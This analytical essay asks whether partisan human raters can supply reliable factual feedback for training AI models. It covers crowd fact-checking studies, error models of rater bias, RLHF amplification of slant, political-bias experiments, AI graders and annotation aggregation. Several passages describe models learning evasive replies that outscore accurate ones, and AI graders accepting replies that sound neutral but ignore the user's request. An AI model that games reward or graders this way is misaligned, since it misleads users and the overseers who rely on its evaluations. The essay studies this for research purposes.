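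The crowd did much better on articles where the fact-checkers agreed. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.92 on the 102 articles with a unanimous rating, and between 0.74 and 0.78 on the 105 disputed articles. With a fixed cut-off between true and not true, the crowd would have correctly classified 82.6% of the unanimously rated articles and 74.2% of the disputed ones.

Some of the crowd's apparent mistakes on disputed articles may reflect flaws in the answer key. The fact-checkers split two to one on 87 of these articles and gave three different ratings on the other 18, which left no majority for the crowd to match. Other fact-checkers might have rated many of these articles differently. Still, contested claims are likely to resemble the disputed articles more than the unanimous ones, so an AUC of about 0.76 is a safer expectation for them than 0.91.

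### Crowds from one party

Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than Republicans did, even on non-political articles, where party loyalty should matter less. Yet a crowd of 26 Democrats did not do significantly better than a politically balanced crowd of the same size. Neither did balanced crowds chosen for political knowledge or reflective thinking. In a large enough crowd, the weaker raters' random errors tend to cancel out, so the result reflects the better raters' judgments. Choosing better raters mainly saved money, because roughly half as many were needed to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement with one another.

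The partisan difference was larger in Resnick and colleagues' study. Among raters who did no research, three or four liberals matched one journalist, but 18 conservatives did not. When raters did research individually, about two liberals or between five and six conservatives matched one journalist. On the political articles, 18 conservatives failed to match one journalist whether or not they did research.

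A developer who wanted only to imitate journalists might therefore recruit liberals, but this would be a mistake if the two groups share errors, which neither study can rule out. Allen and colleagues also warn that their participants were not nationally representative. They did not pay raters for agreeing with fact-checkers, because the crowd would then face the same accusations of liberal bias. They cite a poll in which 70% of Republicans called fact-checkers biased.

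### Fresh stories from unreliable sites

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, reached a less favourable conclusion. Each day for 39 days, they took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and neither. About 90 Americans and a panel of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication. The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the correct answer.

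Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* (2021) reports that simple votes by randomly drawn or politically balanced crowds matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. An individual fact-checker matched the others' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. The two best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles.

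The choice of articles explains part of the difference from Allen and colleagues' results. Resnick and colleagues later had their own raters and journalists judge 98 of the articles from low-quality sites. The journalists' judgments correlated with one another at only 0.47, compared with 0.65 for all the articles in their study. It took about 16 raters who did no research to match one journalist, twice as many as on the Facebook articles. Stories from low-quality sites therefore seem harder for everyone to judge, especially for people who don't look anything up.

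However, those raters eventually matched a journalist, unlike Godel and colleagues' crowds. One reason may be that Resnick's raters judged the articles weeks or months later, after fact-checks could have appeared.

The scoring method may matter as much. Allen and colleagues averaged scores, while Godel and colleagues' simple rules took the most common answer. If raters are too trusting and score every article a point too high, the crowd's correlation and AUC don't fall, but a majority may rate many misleading articles "true". Machine-learning methods can learn to correct for this, which may be one reason some of these methods beat a simple vote. Allen and colleagues' best cut-off for calling an article true was likewise slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

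Godel and colleagues' benchmark is also uncertain. Resnick and colleagues note that the crowd was compared with the full panel's verdict, while each fact-checker was compared with the verdict of a panel with one fewer member. Depending on how ties were resolved, this could have made the fact-checkers look better or worse than they were. The sample was also small, at 135 articles. If a crowd and a fact-checker were both right 65% of the time, each could easily score anywhere from 57% to 73% on a sample of that size.

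Godel and colleagues suggest that their crowd did poorly partly because its raters saw full articles, while Allen and colleagues' raters saw only headlines. This explanation is less convincing, since Resnick and colleagues' raters also had the full articles and did better than the headline readers.

Matching PolitiFact's ratings is a different test, because the crowd has to place a politician's statement on a graded scale. Soprano ran a series of studies using statements checked by PolitiFact and by the Australian organisation RMIT ABC Fact Check. The crowd often matched the experts, but the quality of its judgments depended partly on when people judged a statement. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* cites evidence that crowds do better with coarse scales of about three levels, which is unsurprising given that professional fact-checkers disagree about the middle of finer scales. Because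 of that disagreement, a crowd that can't tell Half True from Mostly False may be no worse than a second fact-checking organisation.

In a 2024 review of this research, Cameron Martel, Jennifer Allen, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand concluded that crowds can identify misinformation at scale. The abstract, quoted in beSpacific's *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, describes strong correlations between crowds and fact-checkers across different designs, materials and groups of people. That is good evidence that Allen and colleagues' 2021 result wasn't due to chance, although three of the reviewers also wrote that paper. A crowd's ratings could also correlate strongly with fact-checkers' and still be somewhat less accurate than a professional's. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, the reviewers argue that Democrats' and Republicans'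 biases essentially cancel out in balanced crowds because they are symmetrical. Gallup's 2024 crime question is a counterexample, since one party's error was much larger than the other's.

### When partisans compare notes

People in the crowds described so far worked alone. In *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (2019), Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola tested what happens when partisans see one another's answers. They put people into all-Democrat or all-Republican groups and asked for numerical estimates on politically charged topics, such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama. Participants could revise their estimates after seeing other members' answers. Penn Today reports that individual beliefs became 35% more accurate and that the two parties' estimates moved closer together, though the parties never exchanged information.

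A group's average guess can become more accurate if people who are nearly right keep their guesses while others move toward the average. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and five people guess 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, for an average of 30. If the first person doesn't move and the others go halfway to the average, the new guesses are 10, 25, 30, 35 and 40. Their average is 28, and the average error has shrunk from 20 to 18. If the people furthest from the truth were the ones who didn't move, the group's average would become less accurate.

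A true-or-false verdict has no halfway point, so the effect may not occur in ordinary fact-checking. Asking for probabilities could help. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public’s judgments of news veracity*, people of every political orientation were more likely to improve their judgments of news when they exchanged probabilities rather than true-or-false answers.

Exchange can also do harm. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depends on both how centralised the network is and how people's first estimates are distributed. Becker and colleagues' participants were motivated to be accurate, and Becker cautions that a group that wanted to stir up controversy might behave differently. A developer who lets raters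 exchange verdicts could record each rater's independent verdict first, to check whether the exchange helped.

Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, studied about 400,000 teams of editors on English-language Wikipedia. They estimated each editor's politics on a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on how much the editor had contributed to articles about American liberalism and conservatism. They measured a team's polarization as the variance of its members' scores. More polarized teams produced better articles on politics, social issues and even science. These teams argued at greater length about fewer topics, cited Wikipedia's rules more often, and had fewer toxic exchanges.

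For political articles, a one-unit rise in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 19. One unit is the difference between a team whose members all have the same politics and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the effect holds at that scale, a rise of 0.04 would increase the odds by about 12%.

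A machine-learning model rated the articles' quality from their features, without checking their facts. The measure of editors' politics was also rough, with a correlation of only 0.35 with the party that 28 editors reported in a survey. Editors also chose which articles to work on, so the best articles may have attracted a politically mixed group for other reasons. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of Wikipedias in Serbo-Croatian languages, also treats political division among Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength, because long arguments can lead to articles that present several points of view. That is good for an encyclopedia, but such articles can still contain factual errors.

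Neither kind of collaboration closely resembles RLHF, in which raters usually work alone and choose between finished answers. The Wikipedia findings are more relevant to developers who ask people to write or correct model answers and could assign editors with opposing politics to the same answer.

### From headlines to AI answers

The findings about crowds transfer best to short, checkable claims that the developer assigns to hired American raters, such as a model's statement that violent crime fell last year. These raters can't choose what to judge, and they gain little by being partisan. They may know that their verdicts will train a widely used model, but this need not make them more partisan. Allen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a crowd rated news publishers about equally well whether or not people were told that their ratings would affect what social media users saw.

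Even then, the developer needs several ratings for each claim. Allen and colleagues stress that individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well.

Comparing two AI answers may also be harder than comparing two headlines. Allen and colleagues' AUC describes random pairs of articles, which usually differ in subject and publisher. A rater can often spot the false one by its lurid topic or tone. Two replies from the same model to the same question share a subject and a style, so the rater has to know or find out which facts are right. An AUC of 0.86 for headlines therefore doesn't mean a crowd will pick the more accurate reply 86% of the time.

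**Long answers.** The researchers kept only articles with a factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, and asked raters to judge the central claim. A long answer might contain 20 claims, with a false one in the middle. If a crowd judged each claim correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would judge all 20 correctly only 12% of the time. The developer could split the answer into separate claims, but if ten raters each took 36 seconds per claim, one answer would take about two hours of combined rating time and cost about $18 at the study's rate of pay. Splitting would also hide anything misleading about which facts the answer included or left out.

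**Self-selected raters.** Many chatbots let users approve or reject an answer with a click, but the users who do may not be typical. Allen and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply when people choose what to rate, partly because organised groups could flood the system. *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (2022) found that volunteer contributors to Birdwatch mostly checked the same topics as professionals and sometimes reached a correct verdict far sooner. But they relied on different sources, and their ratings of those sources' quality were markedly biased compared with a professional journalistic tool. *Community moderation and the new epistemology of fact checking on social media* argues that such volunteers cannot replace professional fact-checkers, because political leanings and culture shape what people consider misleading.

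Allen and colleagues note that Democrats and Republicans are about equally numerous, so neither side dominates an average. Suppose instead that an ethnic majority makes up 80% of a country, and that 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority believe a false rumour about the minority. A representative panel would endorse the rumour by 74% to 26%. A panel with equal numbers from each group would split 50–50, so it wouldn't endorse the rumour, but it wouldn't identify it as false either. In a country with five parties, or where religion divides people more than party does, the developer must also decide which groups to balance, and none of these studies shows how to do that.

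**Claims on which fact-checkers split.** Allen and colleagues advise against treating one fact-checker's rating as the truth when training a model, and prefer a continuous crowd score to a sharp division between true and false. A score near the middle of the scale can preserve real uncertainty that a yes-or-no label would erase. But a claim averages 4 out of 7 whether ten raters all give it a 4 or five Democrats give it a 1 and five Republicans give it a 7. The first panel may be correctly reporting that the evidence is ambiguous, but if the claim has a clear answer, at least half of the second panel is badly wrong. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to keep each rater's score and political affiliation.

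## What does partisan feedback do to a model trained on it?

A model trained on partisan verdicts can learn their slant, and under common training methods it can end up more slanted than the raters. In experiments, small models have picked up political preferences from feedback. But none of these experiments measured the accuracy of a model trained on factual verdicts from raters whose party was known, so the size of the effect on accuracy can so far only be estimated by calculation.

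### What more raters can't fix

Resnick and colleagues' model splits each rating into truth, a group offset and noise. We can divide the offset further, into an error c that both parties share and a party slant b. For raters who score an answer's accuracy from 1 to 7:

rating = truth + c ± b + noise

If everyone relies on the same outdated statistic, for example, the resulting error is part of c. The slant b raises the scores of raters whose party the answer helps and lowers the scores of raters whose party it hurts. If a share p of the panel belongs to the party that the answer helps, the panel's average score is off by:

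panel bias = c + (2p − 1)b

The number of raters doesn't appear in this formula. It affects only the noise, which shrinks in proportion to the square root of the panel's size. The table below assumes that c is 0.5, b is 1 and the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of 2. The typical error combines bias and noise by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. (A panel of 25 can't split exactly 70–30 or 50–50, so the shares are the weights given to each party's average.)

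| Party split | Bias | Typical error, 25 raters | Typical error, 2,500 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 50–50 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Hiring a hundred times as many raters reduces the 70–30 panel's error by less than a tenth. Balancing the original 25 raters reduces it by about a third and costs nothing extra. However large the balanced panel is, it is still off by half a point, because balancing removes b but not c.

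Balance removes b completely only if the two parties are equally slanted. If all raters share an error of 0.5 points, and one party's raters add another 1.5 while the other's subtract 0.5, a balanced panel keeps half the difference between the slants, and its total bias is 1. A developer can't detect this from the scores alone, because one party's average would be 2 points too high and the other's exactly right, the same as with a shared error of 1 and equal, opposite slants of 1. The developer can measure the gap between the parties, but needs an answer key to find out how far the midpoint is from the truth.

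Gallup's crime question shows that the gap between the parties can move separately from their midpoint, which is the share of wrong answers a balanced panel would give. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the gap fell from 61 percentage points to 10, but the midpoint fell only from 59.5% to 40%. Someone who tracked only the gap would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

An unbalanced panel can even be more accurate than a balanced one. With the numbers in the table, a panel with only a quarter of its raters from the favoured party would have no bias, because its slant would cancel the shared error. But a developer couldn't use this without already knowing c, which will differ from claim to claim.

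The direction of the slant also depends on the claim. The 70–30 panel overrates answers by 0.9 points when they help its larger party and by only 0.1 when they help the other. Across a dataset with equal numbers of each, its average error is 0.5, the same as a balanced panel's, so the developer would have to check the two kinds of answer separately to find the slant.

### Noise that leans

In the error model, noise is assumed to have no direction, which may be too generous. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for raters who contradicted themselves in two public datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, one rater gave 100 to a request to help override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and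 0 to a reworded version of it.

Such contradictions do not appear to average out as random errors would. The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Some of what looks like noise may therefore belong in c in the error model.

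Part of this pattern could come from the rating scale, since a rater who gives almost everything 95 has little room to be inconsistent. Consistent raters can also be wrong, since a committed partisan could pass every consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model.

Raters' ideology explained little or none of the inconsistency. If that holds more widely, dropping inconsistent raters wouldn't change a panel's political slant much, and choosing raters by party wouldn't make them more consistent. Raters from different parties can also disagree about a political answer for reasons unrelated to party, since even one rater can give the same answer quite different scores. One PRISM rater gave 63 and then 85 to a reply in which a model agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

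### How training can enlarge a slant

Comparing replies in RLHF removes errors that affect both replies equally, but not errors that favour one of them, such as a shared preference for the reply that sounds more confident.

Suppose a model can answer a question accurately or inaccurately, and 90% of raters from Party A prefer the accurate answer, but only 20% of raters from Party B do. If 60% of the raters are from Party A and 40% are from Party B, then 62% of all raters prefer the accurate answer (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). If those proportions are reversed, only 48% do.

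Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which ties the probability that a rater prefers one reply to the difference between the two replies' scores. If the reward model fits the pool's preferences exactly, the difference is:

reward gap = ln(support / (1 − support))

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use the same formula in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* to show that a reward model trained on a mixture of raters learns the average of their preferences. Their paper concerns raters under stress and offers a hypothesis rather than a finding, but the reasoning also applies to partisanship. Aggregating ratings does not remove a persistent tilt in the mixture, even if every rater works independently. If raters also influence one another or share conditions that sway them, each additional rating adds less new information.

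The developer then trains the language model to give high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the odds of the accurate reply are:

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / penalty weight)

With even starting odds and a penalty weight of 0.1, the make-up of the pool has a drastic effect.

| Raters from Party A | Support for the accurate reply | Reward gap | How often the trained model gives it |
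|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 0.49 | 99% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 40% | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the trained model would match the pool's split, giving the accurate reply 62%, 55% or 48% of the time. A weight of 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, so a narrow majority among raters becomes a much larger majority in the model's replies. In this example, the model's more frequent reply switches between accurate and inaccurate when about 43% of the pool comes from Party A.

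On a second question, the parties might swap roles, so that 20% of Party A's raters and 90% of Party B's prefer the accurate reply. The pool that produced 99% accuracy on the first question would produce 31% on this one. The resulting model would be reliable when the facts suit Party A and usually wrong when they suit Party B. A balanced pool would produce 88% accuracy on both questions. Balance works well here because the parties' errors mirror each other. If only 40% of Party A and 20% of Party B preferred the accurate reply, no mixture of the two would give it a majority.

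The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the model has only two possible replies. It also assumes that the reward model fits the raters' support exactly, can't tell which party a rater belongs to, and learns from each rater's label separately. If the developer first combined the labels by majority vote, the reward gap would keep growing until some other feature of training limited it. Finally, the calculation assumes that training reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, which real training may not do.

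The most unrealistic assumption may be that the reward model learns about each question in isolation. A real reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons at once. Labels on uncontested questions could train it to score well-sourced replies higher, which would raise the accurate reply's score even where partisans reject it. But partisan labels could just as well slant its scores on questions where raters would have agreed.

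A balanced panel can still teach a model to avoid a fact that one party dislikes, without teaching it anything false. Suppose the model could give a third reply, that it is hard to say whether crime is rising, and 40% of Party A's raters and 85% of Party B's prefer this to the accurate reply. The evasive reply would win 58% of comparisons in the 60–40 pool and 62.5% in a balanced one. If the model had only these two replies to choose from and started out equally likely to give either, training would lead it to give the evasive one 96% of the time with the first pool and 99% with the second.

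### Training on one side's feedback

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues tested whether raters' politics change the model trained on their feedback. They simulated raters using Pew Research Center surveys, which record how Democrats and Republicans answer multiple-choice questions. They then used direct preference optimization to train one copy of a language model on feedback from a pool of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and an identical copy on feedback from a pool with those proportions reversed.

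The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. Across five runs, the copies chose different answers to an average of 40.9% of questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. The researchers didn't train two copies on feedback from the same pool for comparison, so some of these differences may be accidents of training. The direction of the differences is less likely to be accidental. In every run of every model, the copy trained mainly by Democrats gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. For any one model, chance would produce that result in all five runs only about 3% of the time.

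The slant also spread to subjects left out of training. When the researchers removed a whole policy area, such as economics and welfare, the Qwen copies still differed on about a third or more of the questions in that area, and in the expected direction. Mistral showed a stable effect mainly on economic questions, and the direction of GPT-OSS's differences varied with the topic and the wording of the prompt. Keeping the most contentious topics away from raters would therefore give uneven protection against slant.

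In one side experiment, gentler training cut the disagreement to 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral, which fits the idea that the strength of optimisation determines how much of a slant reaches the output. In another, the researchers raised the number of simulated raters per question from 10 to 20 to 50, and disagreement between copies of a smaller Qwen model rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9%. This fits the error model, in which more raters make a slant easier to distinguish from noise. However, more raters probably also meant more training examples, and the researchers ran each condition only once.

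Using copies of the same small model, Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. Disagreement between the copies fell from 31.9% to 3.8%, but pooling feedback this way doesn't ensure that their answers are correct.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much partisans agree with each other. Each simulated Democrat preferred whichever available answer was most popular among Democrats, whereas real Democrats often disagree. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao et al., 2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany and found only modest agreement about whether a reply was toxic, both among liberals (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39) and among conservatives (0.33).

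Ali and colleagues trained models on real participants' ratings of replies to prompts about gender. The ratings covered qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. For each of seven models, the researchers trained one copy on liberals' ratings and another on an equal number of conservatives' ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the copies' replies. The copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 0.05 higher on emotional awareness (which the researchers describe as five percentage points) than those trained on conservatives' ratings, but toxicity did not differ significantly.

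This is the better evidence that real raters' politics can affect a model, but the effect is small and depends on the scorer. Conservatives had rated the same replies as more emotionally aware than liberals had, so the two groups apparently had different standards. If GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to the liberals', it would give higher scores to the copies trained on their ratings, regardless of which standard is better. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, so its scores aren't arbitrary, but they could still reflect one group's standard more than the other's.

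Neither experiment asked raters whether anything was true. Törnberg and colleagues used opinion questions, most of which have no correct answer, and emotional awareness isn't a matter of fact the way a crime rate is. A direct test would recruit Republicans and Democrats to compare replies to factual questions that have official answers, train one copy of a model on each party's choices, and measure both copies' errors on new claims that favor one side or the other. It would also need several copies trained on different samples of the same party's choices, to show how much copies differ by chance. Without such a test, the 99% and 31% in the example above only illustrate what could happen.

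A developer that trains its model on feedback from its own users may not control the evaluators' politics. Törnberg and colleagues draw on a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude, even when an accurate answer earned them money. In a simulation of 5,000 users and four models, small initial differences grew as each model attracted like-minded users and learned from them. Strong enough regularisation, which pulls all the models towards a common baseline, prevented this growth. The researchers don't predict that real models will diverge this way, and they haven't tested whether users would notice the differences that training produced.

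### A slanted model without slanted raters

We can't infer from a model's slant that its raters were slanted, as an early result shows. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, which covered science questions, facts about people and places from Wikipedia, common misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by AI models. Almost none of the data was political, and the researchers removed what political content they found.

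The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Across three model sizes and four datasets, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 cases. Larger models usually had a bigger slant.

Partisan raters could not have produced this result by favoring their own side, because the training labels were about subjects like chemistry and geography, and the political statements had no human ratings. The 12 cases are weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments would be, since they share the same family of base models, the same four datasets and the same test statements.

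One possible cause of the slant is pretraining. If scientific writing and left-leaning positions on climate often appear together in pretraining text, then training a model to favour scientific facts could also raise its scores for those positions. The variation by topic partly fits this explanation. The slant was strongest on labour unions and also favoured the left on renewable energy and climate, but it reversed on taxation and the death penalty.

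Wording could also explain the slant. If false statements in the training data contained more negative words, and right-leaning test statements did too, a reward model could penalise both for their style. Fulay and colleagues checked this by training a much simpler model that used only short sequences of words. On the AI-written facts, it showed a slant similar to that of the full models, so style may explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, it showed no clear relationship. The check can't detect subtler differences in tone, though, and GPT-3.5, which wrote all the political statements, may have made one side sound more reasonable.

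Some left-leaning statements may have had better factual support. That can't be the full explanation, because most of the statements are about what the government should do, and training on facts shouldn't favour either side of a disagreement about values.

The same study found a left slant in three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. This evidence is more relevant to partisan raters, but the study didn't connect the models' scores to the raters' parties, and any of the causes above could have contributed. A developer who finds a slant in a reward model should test the starting model and the wording of the test before blaming the raters, because replacing them won't help if the slant came from elsewhere.

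### Neutral answers and partisan knowledge

Training can also hide political differences that a model has learned. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completed 84 sentence openings before and after training on preferences. The earlier version often took sides. For example, it called Medicare for All a disaster and treated access to abortion as a right. The later version described Medicare for All neutrally and summarised arguments for and against abortion access.

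To see what had changed inside the model, Tam used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Tam trained the probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Using only the later version's activity, it ranked a random Republican's tweet as more Republican than a random Democrat's about 94% of the time. So the model could still distinguish the parties after preference training, even though its answers were no longer partisan.

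Tam then pushed the model's internal activity towards patterns associated with attacks on Joe Biden or with progressive advocacy. The earlier version's text changed to match, describing federal diversity programmes as "a joke" under one push and a moral imperative under the other. The later version kept producing balanced descriptions.

Tam concludes that preference training disconnected the partisan patterns from the output without deleting them. This conclusion may be too strong, since Tam's earlier work reversed the later version's political stances by pushing along the probe's overall direction. The evidence also comes from one small model, trained with direct preference optimization rather than reinforcement learning. Tam built the probe for the later version, so its scores for the earlier version don't reliably measure partisanship.

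A model needs to know how the parties differ to describe both sides fairly. The concern is that it may answer an anonymous question neutrally but answer differently when it can infer the user's politics. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that stated each user's party. One of the models, Mistral, learned to agree with whoever was asking, and gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to roughly a fifth of new questions. Qwen hardly distinguished between the two parties.

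ChatGPT, a deployed product, shows signs of something similar. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton had 160 users in five states ask about the midterm elections from their own accounts, with the memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, as rated by two AI judges. The shift was small and came from what the answers emphasised, and the results are preliminary. An evaluation that used only fresh accounts would have missed it. The audit doesn't show that human feedback caused the shift, since a model might tailor its answers for other reasons.

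### Slant that both parties perceive

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 trained models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did.

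Partisan hostility alone can't explain a slant that Democrats also perceive. In the error model, the difference between the parties' ratings reflects b, but the part they share is either a real slant or a shared error. The ratings don't show which it is, or how any slant got into the models. Raters, the text used in early training, and companies' own instructions could all have contributed.

A response can also seem slanted without being factually wrong. Many of the questions were about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model favoured abolition and left out deterrence and victims' families, and people reasonably saw that as taking a side. On a factual question, a correct answer can sound just as partisan. In November 2026, a plain statement that crime had fallen would have agreed with the FBI but contradicted 45% of Democrats.

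When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more. The answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. This style improves answers about the death penalty, but a model rewarded for it on every political question could learn to give evasive answers about crime. Hall acknowledges that what people consider neutral may not be correct, and says some facts should outweigh perceptions of slant. The team planned to test clear factual questions next, and Hall suspected that simply stating facts might look biased.

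### Who grades political answers now?

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe using AI models, rather than people, to grade political answers. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the GPT-5 thinking model grades replies to about 500 questions on 100 topics. It checks for five faults, including expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and dismissing the user's viewpoint. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate its standards and used them to check the grader. OpenAI says it built the evaluation to train its models as well as test them.

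*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that since early 2024 Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a written list of traits, one of which is that a reader shouldn't be able to identify the model as liberal or conservative. To test the result, Anthropic gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides, and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the two replies in each pair.

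These methods replace many raters' politics with the judgement of whoever wrote the standard and any slant in the grading model. In Coyne's terms, this is closer to extension than to evidence, because the grader's job is to apply the company's rules. These methods avoid an accidental 60–40 political split on a panel of raters, but a slanted grader may skew every grade in the same direction, and running it more often won't help.

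Anthropic reports that two graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, agreed on whether a pair of replies was even-handed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. If each grader called 90% of pairs even-handed, which is about the average score of the six models tested, chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.56 for the AI graders and 0.17 for the human graders. The AI graders would still agree with each other far more than the human graders did, but models trained on similar text and feedback could also share errors.

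The graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Here an AI grader showed the same weakness that lets an evasive reply beat an accurate one.

Neither company's test measures whether political answers are true. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims, but its test scores even-handedness, acknowledgement of opposing views, and refusals. OpenAI's test checks for five faults in how a model presents and discusses political views. A model could pass both tests while giving equal space to a true claim and a false one.

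OpenAI says in *Intellectual freedom by design* that it held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, and that these sessions inform how it evaluates its models. However, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account of political bias gives the party affiliations of the people whose preferences helped train the models, or compares the labels of raters from different parties. Outsiders therefore can't estimate p or b for either company, let alone c.

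Some newer training methods avoid raters by rewarding answers that a computer can check, such as code that passes a test. Tam notes that this approach produced the current generation of reasoning models. It could work for a claim about an official crime count, but it is much less suited to deciding whether a reply about the national debt is misleading. Developers still need a person's judgement for that, or a grader trained on such judgements.

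## Can aggregation recover the truth when raters split by party?

Ratings alone can't reliably reveal the truth when raters split by party. Every rule for combining ratings relies on an assumption about how raters go wrong, and partisanship can violate it. Bridging, the rule X uses for Community Notes, is good at keeping out claims that only one side accepts. But it also holds back most notes on divisive topics, including accurate ones, and it can't detect an error that both parties share.

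A majority vote works if raters are usually right and make their mistakes independently. With 11 such raters, the majority is right about 75% of the time if each has a 60% chance of being right. If each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because the claim favors the party most of them support, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding more such raters lowers that figure. As the error model showed, a balanced average removes party slant only if the two sides' slants are equal and opposite. Other rules are designed to detect when a majority is wrong.

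### Estimating who is reliable

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to give more weight to reliable raters without knowing in advance who they are. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* sets out the two calculations at its core, which a computer repeats in turn. Applied to true-or-false claims, the method works like this:

1. Make a first guess at the answers, for instance by majority vote.
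2. Treat those answers as correct, and estimate how often each rater says "true" about true claims and "false" about false ones.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

If a rater is right 90% of the time on both true and false claims, their "true" verdict multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The same verdict from a rater who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by only 1.5. One 90% rater can therefore outweigh five 60% raters, who together multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

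The Dawid–Skene method can help a great deal when raters differ in skill. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a simulation with twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. With three ratings per item and annotators who missed true matches more often than they raised false ones, the method recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, compared with 79.4% for majority vote. Without the adversarial annotators, its advantage was only 3 to 3.5 percentage points.

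The method's key assumption, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is that raters' answers are independent once the true answer is fixed, so knowing that one rater got a claim wrong shouldn't help predict whether another did. Raters from the same party break this assumption when they share mistakes. The method measures reliability by agreement with other raters, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) calls "a popularity contest for labels".

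Suppose three raters from Party A and two from Party B judge 100 claims. All five are right about 60 of them. Party A's raters are all wrong about another 20, and Party B's raters are all wrong about the last 20. Half the claims in each group are true. Every rater is therefore right 80% of the time, but the estimates of their accuracy are very different.

| | Actual accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
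|---|---|---|
| Party A's three raters | 80% | 100% |
| Party B's two raters | 80% | 60% |

The majority always sides with Party A, so step 2 estimates that A's raters never make mistakes. Step 3 then gives them more weight, and the answers never change. Using 3,000 raters from Party A and 2,000 from Party B would produce the same estimates.

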